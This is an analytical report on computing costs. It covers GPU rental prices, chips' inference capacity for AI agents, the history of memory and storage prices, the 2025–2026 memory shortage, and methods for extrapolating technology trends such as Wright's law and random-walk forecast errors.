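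H100 rents fell sharply in 2025. Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June, according to IntuitionLabs, and by late 2025 smaller providers were charging $1.49 to $2.99 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* says the industry expected rents to drop considerably further as Blackwell chips, which compute much more cheaply, came into use.

H100 rents rose by nearly 40%, from what must have been about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in the first half of 2026, according to *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*. A dollar then bought nearly 30% less H100 time than it had in October. Existing customers were keeping their chips, and new customers faced long waits for Blackwell. SemiAnalysis also cites the rapid adoption of open-weight models, which any company can run on rented chips, and a steep rise in memory prices from January.

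Rents stayed high later in the year. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* reports that several providers' list prices were still rising in October 2026. Amazon charged $5.97 an hour for H100s that customers reserved and paid for in advance, and $6.88 on demand. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists on-demand prices from about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39. The difference between $2.35 and $3.39 is not good evidence of a further increase, because the two figures may cover different providers and contract lengths.

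Even an average of the same providers' prices can mislead. If three providers charge $2, $3 and $7, the average is $4. If the most expensive one runs out of chips and stops quoting a price, the average falls to $2.50 although nobody has cut prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average, meant to limit such jumps, that combines quotes from cloud companies and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices.

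High prices for old chips are a sign of scarcity. A GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 bought for $26,000, so a buyer who could get unlimited GB300s should have paid no more than about $11,000 for an H100. Rents are therefore a better measure of what computing costs a customer today than purchase prices, which are a better guide to how fast the technology is improving.

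### Capacity for running agents

All of these measures count arithmetic, but memory bandwidth is often what limits how fast a chip can run a trained language model, which is called inference. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. If the weights are 8-bit numbers, the chip does about two operations per user for each byte it reads, a multiplication and an addition. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the chip could do nearly 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With a single user, it would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

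Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for each user's entire session so far, in a store called the key-value cache. AI agents run long sessions in which they read files, call other programs and add the results to their context. This makes their caches large, so memory can fill up long before the arithmetic circuits are busy.

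The table shows how much memory each group of linked chips would have left for users' sessions after storing one copy of a model with 600 gigabytes of weights.

| System | Total memory (GB) | Left for sessions (GB) | Left per chip (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s (80 GB each) | 640 | 40 | 5 |
| Server with 8 H200s (141 GB each) | 1,128 | 528 | 66 |
| Rack with 72 GB300s (288 GB each) | 20,736 | 20,136 | 280 |

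The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 13 times as much room for sessions per chip. The GB300 has 56 times as much as the H100. The real differences are smaller because operators can spread a model over several H100 servers, although the links between servers are slower than those inside them. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) therefore models a chip's performance from its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips synchronise.

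Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index takes a similar approach. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced it in November to compare chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. The index uses fixed workloads and expresses capacity in GB300-equivalents. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the H100's capacity for running agents, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Connecting chips in groups of 72 adds a lot of capacity. A GB300 in such a rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both use the same generation of silicon.

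The choice of measure therefore has a huge effect on the apparent fall in cost. At roughly $42,000, a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 did in 2025. Compared with the H100, a dollar spent on GB300s buys:

- 1.5 times as many 8-bit FLOP/s;
- 2.3 times as much TPP, which gives credit for the fast 4-bit mode;
- about 15 times as much capacity for running agents.

These ratios leave out the cost of the server or rack, which would probably reduce the GB300's advantage somewhat.

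Measurements give some support to Li's 25-fold figure, which comes from a model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 20-fold gain on this test for the GB300 over the H100's generation. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the test mainly measures agents per megawatt, not per chip. SemiAnalysis measured GB300 gains over the H100 of up to 65-fold with both chips at 8 bits and up to 100-fold with the GB300 at 4 bits, but these are the most favourable results, not averages.

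Gains vary so much because a system's inference speed depends on how many requests it handles at once. In a test described by Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack produced 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 for each. With only five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each. An operator can choose high total output or fast responses, and a chip that is far ahead in one setting may be only slightly ahead in another.

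The cost of AI computing also depends on the workload. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on a dataset of agents' coding sessions because its older tests used single requests of fixed length, which put much less strain on memory. Better storage can also raise output without any new AI chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that in one test with eight B300s, adding shared flash storage for old context increased output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without that storage, 60% of input processing was repeat work on context the system had already processed.

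The same distinction explains why the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, as Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports. Dividing one by the other shows that each unit of 8-bit capacity could, on average, do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. A GB300 can do ten times as much agent work per 8-bit FLOP/s as an H100 (25 / 2.5), so a change in the mix of chips is enough to produce this result. Here is a simplified example with only those two chips:

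1. At the start, the world has 100 units of 8-bit capacity, 60 in H100s and 40 in GB300s. If a unit of H100s counts as one unit of agent capacity, a unit of GB300s counts as ten, and the total is 60 + 400 = 460.
2. A year later, total 8-bit capacity has grown 2.6-fold to 260 units. All 160 new units are GB300s, so agent capacity is 60 + 2,000 = 2,060.
3. Agent capacity has grown 4.5-fold (2,060 / 460).

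If 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold again the following year and all the added chips were still GB300s, agent capacity would grow only 3-fold, because GB300s would already make up most of the stock. Agent capacity can keep growing much faster than FLOP/s only if each new generation brings another large improvement in memory, networking or precision. Nvidia says that Rubin brings such an improvement. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Rubin rack produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack on agents' coding work, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. Typical gains will probably be smaller than these figures, which are the manufacturer's best cases, but Rubin's rated 8-bit speed is only 3.5 times the GB300's, so agent capacity could still grow faster than FLOP/s.

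## Have memory and storage become cheaper at the same rate?

No. From the early 1980s to 2010, a dollar bought about 60% more DRAM and 80% more hard-disk space each year, but over the next decade these gains fell to 17% and 12%. Price declines for SRAM, the small, fast memory on processor chips, had already slowed around 1990. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, fell in price fastest after 2010. Then a shortage raised prices so much that DRAM cost about as much in 2026 as it had around 2010.

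### How each kind of memory stores a bit

An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, four of them wired in a loop that stays in one of two states while the power is on. SRAM is very fast because chipmakers can build it beside a processor's arithmetic circuits, but six transistors per cell take up a lot of room. The cells have also nearly stopped shrinking, because small random differences between tiny transistors make the loop unstable. TSMC's SRAM cell covers 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre generation and the main version of its 3-nanometre generation.

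DRAM needs only one transistor per bit, plus a capacitor that holds a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. A capacitor that is too small holds too little charge for the chip to distinguish a 1 from a 0. Manufacturers have therefore made capacitors taller as they made them narrower, and these tall, narrow shapes are now very hard to produce without defects.

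A flash cell traps electrons in a layer surrounded by insulation, where they stay for years without power. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the cell's transistor switches on. A cell stores three bits if the chip can distinguish eight levels of charge, and four bits if it can distinguish 16. Smaller cells hold fewer electrons and interfere more with neighbouring cells. Repeated rewriting wears out the insulation.

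A hard disk magnetises tiny patches of a spinning platter in one of two directions. Each patch contains several magnetic grains, so the patches cannot shrink much further unless the grains do too.

### Prices by decade

The longest price series come from John McCallum, a computer scientist who collected advertised prices going back to the 1950s. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) converts his figures to constant 2020 dollars, and Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends them to 2026 with prices from Amazon. McCallum generally looked for the lowest price, so his series don't show what a typical buyer paid.

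The table gives prices per gigabyte in 2020 dollars. The disk prices up to 2000 come from *digital_storage_price*, mble's online copy of McCallum's list. McCallum did not track SRAM, so its prices come from a textbook by Randal Bryant and David O'Hallaron. All the figures are rounded, and the disk and flash prices for 2010 and 2020 are approximate.

| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
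| SRAM | $60 million | $630,000 | $150,000 | $71,000 | no figure |
| DRAM | $20 million | $88,000 | $1,050 | $15 | $3 |
| Hard disk | $720,000 (1982) | $6,500 | $6.10 | $0.055 | $0.018 |
| Flash | not yet invented | no figure | $360 (2003) | $2 | $0.09 |

McCallum's flash prices are for the cheapest USB drives he could find. He stopped recording them because SSDs had become a better guide to flash prices, according to Our World in Data's *Historical price of flash memory* (2024).

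The next table converts these prices into growth rates. For example, the price of DRAM fell from $15 to $3 between 2010 and 2020, so a dollar bought five times as much, a gain of 17% a year.

| | Before the slowdown | Doubling time | After the slowdown | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 58% a year (1980–1990) | 18 months | 12% a year (1990–2010) | 6 years |
| DRAM | 60% a year (1980–2010) | 18 months | 17% a year (2010–2020) | 4.4 years |
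| Hard disk | 80% a year (1982–2010) | 14 months | 12% a year (2010–2020) | 6 years |
| Flash | 110% a year (2003–2010) | 11 months | 36% a year (2010–2020) | 2.3 years |

Bergal's *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, an AI Impacts analysis, found similar results for DRAM. Its price fell tenfold every five years on average from 1957 to 2020, but since 2010 it had fallen slowly enough that a tenfold drop would take 14 years. At these rates, the amount of DRAM a dollar buys grows by 58% and 18% a year, respectively.

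### What researchers saw in 2014

When Muehlhauser and Rieber reviewed these trends in 2014, they were responding to Ray Kurzweil's claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. They found that DRAM and SRAM, unlike processors, had slowed. For DRAM they quoted a standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, which gives the history in terms of chip capacity:

- For 20 years, manufacturers brought out a chip with four times the capacity every three years, which is growth of 59% a year.
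- From 1998, capacity doubled every two years, or 41% a year.
- From 2006 to 2010, it doubled only once, or 19% a year.

The price per gigabyte of hard disks had fallen exponentially for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat up to 2014. Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded that a natural disaster had slowed the trend, "at least for now".

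DRAM progress slowed further after that. Eight-gigabit DRAM chips appeared in 2014. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) expect capacity per chip to take more than ten years to quadruple from there, which is growth of less than 15% a year.

Disk prices started falling again once the factories recovered, but slowly. The cheapest drives had cost about four cents per gigabyte just before the floods. HumanProgress lists an 8-terabyte drive at $199.27 in late 2018, which works out to 2.5 cents per gigabyte. (HumanProgress gives 1.9 cents, which does not follow from its own figures.) A dollar bought only about 7% more disk space each year. The floods explain the sudden jump in price, but not why prices had fallen so little seven years later.

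### Why disks slowed and flash did not

The main obstacle for disks is heat. At room temperature, random thermal motion occasionally flips a grain's magnetisation, and small grains flip much more easily than large ones. The average time before a grain flips is roughly:

time = *τ*₀ × *e*^(*KV* / *kT*)

*V* is the grain's volume, *K* is how strongly the material resists flipping, *T* is the temperature, *k* is a physical constant and *τ*₀ is about a billionth of a second. If *KV*/*kT* is 60, a grain keeps its direction for billions of years. Halving the grain's length, width and height reduces its volume to an eighth and the ratio to 7.5. The grain then flips after about two microseconds.

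A more resistant material, with a higher *K*, would keep smaller grains stable, but the write head cannot produce a magnetic field strong enough to record on it. Heat-assisted recording therefore uses a laser to heat a tiny spot on the platter to several hundred degrees for about a nanosecond. The material resists much less while it is hot, so the head can write to it, and the bit becomes stable as the spot cools.

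Seagate spent about two decades developing the method and launched 30-terabyte drives based on it in 2024. In the meantime, manufacturers raised capacity by fitting more platters into each drive. Each added platter raises the cost of the drive, so this lowered the price per gigabyte much less than packing more data onto the same platter.

Flash makers reached their own limit in the early 2010s, when cells became so small that they held too few electrons to be reliable. They responded by stacking cells vertically. They deposit dozens or hundreds of thin layers, etch deep holes through the stack, and form a cell wherever a hole crosses a suitable layer. Because one etching step serves many layers, doubling the layers costs much less than making a second chip. The cells could also be larger than before, which made it easier to store three or four bits in each.

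Samsung's first stacked flash chip, in 2013, had 24 layers, and SK Hynix began mass production of a 321-layer chip in late 2024. The number of layers therefore grew about 27% a year, close to Ma and Patterson's estimate that flash capacity doubles every three years. DRAM makers have not yet been able to build layers within a chip in the same way, partly because tall capacitors are hard to stack. High-bandwidth memory does stack DRAM, but manufacturers make each chip separately and then join them, so stacking adds to the cost per gigabyte instead of reducing it.

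### The gap between processing speed and memory bandwidth

AI chips need this expensive memory because processors have sped up much more than memory has. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 (55% a year), while their memory bandwidth, the amount of data they can move to or from memory per second, rose 17-fold (33% a year). A GPU in 2022 could therefore do nearly five times as many operations for each byte it moved as one in 2012.

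The gap is even wider for AI arithmetic. The GB300 has about 130 times the 16-bit speed of the 2016 P100, but only about 11 times its memory bandwidth (8 trillion bytes per second compared with 0.73 trillion).

One reason for the gap is geometric. Arithmetic circuits can fill the whole area of a chip, but the connections to memory usually run along its edges, where there is less room. The bandwidth of a memory stack is:

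bandwidth = number of data pins × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

A stack of HBM3, introduced in 2022, has 1,024 pins that each carry 6.4 billion bits per second, for a total of 819 gigabytes per second. A stack of HBM4, introduced in 2026, has 2,048 pins that each carry 8 billion bits per second, for a total of 2,048 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth per stack rose by a factor of 2.5 in four years, mostly because the number of pins doubled, which makes the stack harder to connect.

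Ma and Patterson found that high-bandwidth memory, which is faster than ordinary memory, cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. They attribute the rise to taller stacks and denser chips, which are harder to manufacture and package. Ordinary DDR4 memory, the type in many older PCs and servers, fell to 0.54 times its 2022 price per gigabyte by 2025.

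Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The estimates cover chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Uncertainty in memory costs alone gives a range of 48% to 56% for the first share and 60% to 67% for the second, so the increase is probably real. Much of the increase came from newer chips with more memory, such as Nvidia's B300.

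Memory is a much smaller share of a chip's price than of its component cost. In Epoch AI's model, the components of an H200 cost $3,480, and the chip sold for about $26,000 in 2025. If memory makes up 60% of the component cost, it costs about $2,100, and doubling its price would add 8% to the price of the chip. Makers of PCs and phones have much thinner margins, so the same increase affects them more.

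### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

Large buyers of memory usually renegotiate their contract prices every quarter. The table shows how these prices change from one quarter to the next, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. The first DRAM figure is an actual change reported by Evertiq (2026), and the rest are forecasts. The forecasts come from TrendForce (2026) for the first quarter, TechSpot (2026) for the second, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) for the third and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) for the fourth.

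| Quarter | DRAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | no figure |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | +55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20%, later cut to 8–13% |

DRAM contract prices rose 5.9-fold between the third quarter of 2025 and the fourth quarter of 2026, using the middle of each range (1.475 × 1.925 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125). Flash prices rose about 3.4-fold during 2026. The 12.5% DRAM increase for the fourth quarter of 2026 may be too low, since Samsung is reportedly raising its prices by around 20% (TrendForce, *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ*, 2026).

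Forecasters underestimated the rise. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted an increase of 18% to 23% for that quarter, up from an earlier forecast of 8% to 13%. The actual increase was more than twice as large.

Shop prices follow the same pattern. In *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All*, Geerling (2025) reports paying $209 for 64 gigabytes of memory early in 2025 and finding the same kit priced at $650 that December. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that from September 2025 to September 2026, average prices rose by 363% for typical 32-gigabyte kits of DDR5, the current type of PC memory, and by 137% for fast 2-terabyte SSDs. The evidence for hard disks is thinner, but Slashdot's *Memory Prices Climb 500% In 12 Months* (2026) reports an increase of more than 125% in the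 year to August 2026.

### How AI caused it

Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the world's DRAM, and they can process only a limited number of silicon wafers. They divide these wafers between ordinary memory for PCs and servers, low-power memory for phones, and high-bandwidth memory for AI chips. *The memory shortage is causing a repricing of consumer electronics* (Willison, 2026) summarises an analysis by the writer David Oks, which found that high-bandwidth memory used to get 2% of the wafers and would get about 20% by the end of 2026.

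A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory also takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because more chips fail during stacking and the vertical connections need extra space and processing. Here is a simplified example with a fixed supply of 100 wafers:

1. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields one unit of memory, and a wafer of high-bandwidth memory yields a third of a unit.
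2. With two wafers for high-bandwidth memory, the factories make 98 units of ordinary DRAM and 0.7 of the other kind.
3. With 20 wafers for high-bandwidth memory, they make 80 and 6.7 units.
4. Ordinary DRAM output has fallen by 18% and total output by 12%, although the factories are as busy as before.

In reality, manufacturers also added capacity and improved their chips, so total output still grew a little. Counterpoint, another research firm, found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per gigabyte must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold (4.69 / 1.04).

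High-bandwidth memory only partly explains the rise in memory prices, because AI data centres also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM and flash. TrendForce attributed the first increases, in late 2025, to cloud companies' orders for server memory. These companies could pay far more than PC makers, since a shortage of memory would leave much more expensive AI chips idle. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027, so the 68% estimate is probably too high.

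### How many years of progress did it undo?

Estimates of how long ago DRAM was last this expensive range from about 15 to 20 years. TechSpot (2026) reported in August that charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire showed prices back at 2007 levels. *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* dates the last similar price per gigabyte to 2009.

Adjusting for inflation gives a slightly later date. Burke and colleagues found 64-gigabyte DDR5 kits selling for $1,300 to $1,400 in September 2026, or $20 to $22 per gigabyte. US consumer prices had risen by a little under 30% since 2020, which makes this $16 or $17 in 2020 dollars, close to the 2010 price of $15. Burke and colleagues' price is an average, while McCallum's figures are the lowest available, so the true setback may be a year or two shorter than 16 years.

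The slowdown after 2010 made the setback much longer than it would otherwise have been. The number of years of progress that a price rise cancels is:

years = ln(price multiple) / ln(1 + *g*)

The 64-gigabyte kits had cost $240 a year earlier, so their price rose about 5.6-fold. That increase cancels 11 years of progress at 17% a year, but would have cancelled less than four years at the 60% annual gains of 1980 to 2010. The other five years come from the period before the shortage, because the $240 kits cost $3.75 per gigabyte, or $3 in 2020 dollars, which was no cheaper than in 2020.

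By the same formula, the rise in SSD prices cancelled about three years of progress and the rise in disk prices about seven. The disk figure is higher, even though disk prices rose slightly less, because they had been falling so slowly.

### Will prices come back down?

Memory prices have fallen back after shortages before. On McCallum's list, the price of DRAM jumped from under $200 to $505 per megabyte in 1988 and was below $50 by the end of 1990. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, and several of these then start production at about the same time, creating a glut. The most recent glut, in 2023, led manufacturers to cut output and investment, which left them with little spare capacity when AI demand grew rapidly.

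Flash already seems to be following this pattern. Han (2026) reported in November, in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, that suppliers of NAND, the usual type of flash, could no longer raise prices after about 18 months of increases. The contract price of a benchmark flash chip then fell by about 8% that month, its first fall in nearly two years, according to TechSpot's *NAND prices fell for the first time in nearly two years*.

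Kwon (2026) reports in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* that TrendForce expects flash contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling afterward. Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, partly because they cannot get enough GPUs, and world flash output will probably grow by 25% to 30% in 2027.

DRAM will take longer than flash to get cheaper. According to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026), North American cloud companies have bought the server memory that Chinese companies gave up, and TrendForce's central scenario puts the first broad fall in contract prices in early 2028. The bank BNP Paribas is more optimistic and expects memory supply to match demand by mid-2027.

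The best evidence for a lasting change is that AI and cloud companies are signing memory contracts for three to five years, as Han (2026) found in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. SK Hynix says it has effectively sold all its DRAM and high-bandwidth memory through 2029, including deals still under negotiation. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028. Burke and colleagues argue that such contracts let manufacturers suppress the old cycle of shortage and glut.

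Manufacturers benefit from predicting a long shortage because it encourages customers to sign long contracts. These contracts may make prices less stable for everyone else. If AI companies have reserved 70 of every 100 units and then want six more, the open market shrinks by 20%, from 30 units to 24. If they cancel six instead, it grows by 20%. A slump in AI investment could therefore lower PC memory prices very quickly, especially if large customers renegotiate their contracts.

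Even so, DRAM contract prices would need to drop by 83% to return to their level in the third quarter of 2025. That would take almost nine years if prices fell by 5% a quarter, and nearly three if they fell by 15%. A glut could bring the old price back sooner, but DRAM cells would still be hard to shrink, so the slow progress that began around 2010 will probably continue after the shortage ends.

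## Are the trends exponential, and how well can they be extrapolated?

Exponential curves fit most measures of computing well for a decade or two at a time. Over longer periods the growth rate changes, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate can be badly wrong. Extending the trend in hard-disk prices from 2010 would have given a 2020 price that was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers have used price records for dozens of technologies to measure how fast such errors grow, so forecasters can at least give a reasonable error range with their forecasts.

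### What Kurzweil and Tuomi disagreed about

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi is the best-known critic of Ray Kurzweil's claim that all information technology grows exponentially. He compared the popular versions of Moore's law with the data in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) and argued that none of them had ever been valid.

Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, and doubling every 18 months about 1.5 billion. But the pace was very uneven. Tuomi found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months from the late 1980s, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Counts then jumped when Intel moved a second block of fast memory from separate chips onto the processor chip. A Celeron chip, for example, went from 7.5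 million transistors to 19 million within a few months of 1998, and all the added transistors were memory.

Tuomi also looked at prices. He cites estimates of how fast desktop computers became cheaper after adjusting for quality, and converts them into halving times:

| Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time according to Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
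| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

Tuomi seems to have used the formula for growth to calculate halving times from falls in cost, which makes the times too long. This matters because he concluded that the cost of computing had never halved every 18 months, but by his own figures it halved faster than that in the late 1990s. (Another estimate he cites, a fall of 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, gives a halving time of 45 months.) The error doesn't affect his main argument that the rate kept changing.

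Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two of his own computers had never existed. One was a machine he used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and executed a quarter of a million instructions per second. The other was a recent $2,000 computer that executed a billion. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi had not claimed this. They think Tuomi used the word "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it very loosely.

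Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially only if its percentage growth rate is constant. A looser definition requires only that the quantity keep multiplying and look roughly straight on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil's two computers are good evidence of exponential growth in the loose sense. If the MIT machine cost $3 million and he bought the other around 2003, performance per dollar rose about 6 million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 19 months on average. But the two computers are no evidence that the growth rate was constant, because an exponential curve fits any two points.

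Tuomi and Kurzweil can therefore both be right about the past, but forecasters need the strict version of the claim that the trends are exponential. After ten years, a dollar buys about 190 times as much computing power at the fastest rate in the table and seven times as much at the slowest.

### Has growth been faster than exponential?

In 2011 Nagy and colleagues tested the strict claim on Koh and Magee's data. They used six series, which cover storage, bandwidth and computation, each measured both as performance and as performance per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. In place of Koh and Magee's constant growth rate, they fitted a more flexible curve:

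*y* = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

Here *y* is performance, *t* is time, and *λ* controls the shape of the curve. As *λ* approaches zero, the curve becomes the ordinary exponential *e*^(*α* + *βt*). Growth is slower than exponential if *λ* is positive and faster if *λ* is negative. When *λ* is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.693 × |*λ*| years every year, so a *λ* of −0.05 shortens it by about 3.5 years per century.

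The test is whether the 95% confidence interval for *λ* includes zero. The interval excluded zero in all six series, and all six values of *λ* were negative. Nagy and colleagues also allowed for persistent errors. If one machine is better than the trend, the next probably will be too, so ten machines in a row above the line are weaker evidence of a bend than ten independent observations would be.

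The result is good evidence that the growth rate has not been constant since the nineteenth century, but much weaker evidence that growth keeps accelerating. A negative *λ* implies that the doubling time eventually reaches zero and performance becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the curve must stop fitting at some point. Nagy and colleagues could not usefully estimate when, because the errors on the dates were too large.

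Two straight lines also fit the data. Nagy and colleagues tried an exponential whose rate changes once, and scored each curve by how well it fits, with a penalty for extra parameters:

score = ln(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower score is better. The two-part exponential beat the smoothly accelerating curve in five of the six series, but by margins too small to decide between them. Kurzweil's preferred double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, usually scored slightly worse. The three curves nearly coincide over the period with data and then diverge widely. If computing switched to a faster rate of improvement in the 1940s, as Nordhaus's figures suggest, a single smooth curve fitted to the whole period will show acceleration even if the rate has been constant since.

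The data are also limited because each series contains only record-breaking machines, so it can never fall. If memory prices rise fivefold, as they did in 2026, the series has no new entries until someone sells memory at a record low price. Nagy and colleagues themselves warned that curves fitted to past data may not predict the future, and the slowdown in ordinary processors, DRAM and hard disks since then does not fit the accelerating curve.

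### Does progress depend on time or on production?

An exponential trend describes progress as a function of time. In 1936, after studying aircraft factories, the engineer Theodore Wright related progress to production instead. According to Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. The usual interpretation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

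The two theories have very different implications. If costs depend on time, a company can wait for cheaper chips. If costs depend on production, chips become cheaper only if somebody keeps buying them, and a collapse in demand would slow progress. Yet the theories usually fit the same data equally well. The economist Devendra Sahal showed why in 1979:

1. Suppose that cost falls exponentially with time: *c* = *B* *e*^(−*at*).
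2. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially: *x* = *A* *e*^(*gt*).
3. Solving the second equation for time gives *t* = ln(*x*/*A*) / *g*.
4. Putting that into the first equation gives *c* = *B* (*x*/*A*)^(−*a*/*g*).

The last line is Wright's law, in which each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*a*/*g*). As long as production grows at a steady rate, an analyst who sees only costs and quantities cannot tell which theory is true.

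For example, if the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by 49% a year, *a* is 0.40, and if cumulative production of computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, *g* is 0.92. The exponent is then 0.435, and each doubling of cumulative production reduces the cost of computing capacity by 26%. Both theories predict 49% growth next year. But if growth in cumulative production slows to 1.4-fold a year (*g* = 0.34), the time-based theory still predicts 49%, while Wright's law predicts only about 16%.

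Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the theories on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware, with between 10 and 39 years of data each. For various past dates, they fitted each formula to the data up to that date and measured how well it predicted later costs. Wright's law predicted best, but the exponential trend was almost as accurate. A formula based on annual rather than cumulative production did worse over short horizons. They dropped a formula that combined time and production because it fitted past data well but made large and erratic forecasting errors.

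Sahal's algebra predicts this similar performance, since cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

To tell the theories apart, researchers need products whose production growth has fluctuated a lot. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that forecasts from Wright's law should be more accurate for such products, because the fluctuations make it easier to estimate how costs respond to production. Few of the 51 products in the study were like this. The study's test also favors Wright's law because it assumes that future production is known, which it wouldn't be in a real forecast.

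Other evidence is mixed. Alberth found in an earlier study that Wright's law was vastly better than a time trend. But Lafond and colleagues cite research by Magee and others on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. Even a clear link between production and cost would not prove that producing more lowers costs, because lower prices also make people buy more.

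The AI boom is a rough test of Wright's law. Quarterly sales of AI computing capacity rose about sixfold in 2023, so the law would have predicted unusually fast growth in performance per dollar. Instead, it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024. This is only weak evidence against the law, because buyers were competing for scarce chips and prices may have been a poor guide to production costs.

### How quickly do forecast errors grow?

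Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the price of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year its logarithm changes by a constant amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the price, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n* is a shock with standard deviation *K*. In this random walk, shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price. If we instead fitted a trend line to all the data, an unusually high price this year would be a temporary deviation, and the forecast would return to the line.

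If *m* is the number of past yearly changes and *τ* is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error of the forecast is:

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the bracket comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift, and it grows faster because the same mistake repeats every year. The two are equal when someone forecasts as far ahead as the data go back. (If *K* comes from only a few years of data, the expected squared error is somewhat larger again.)

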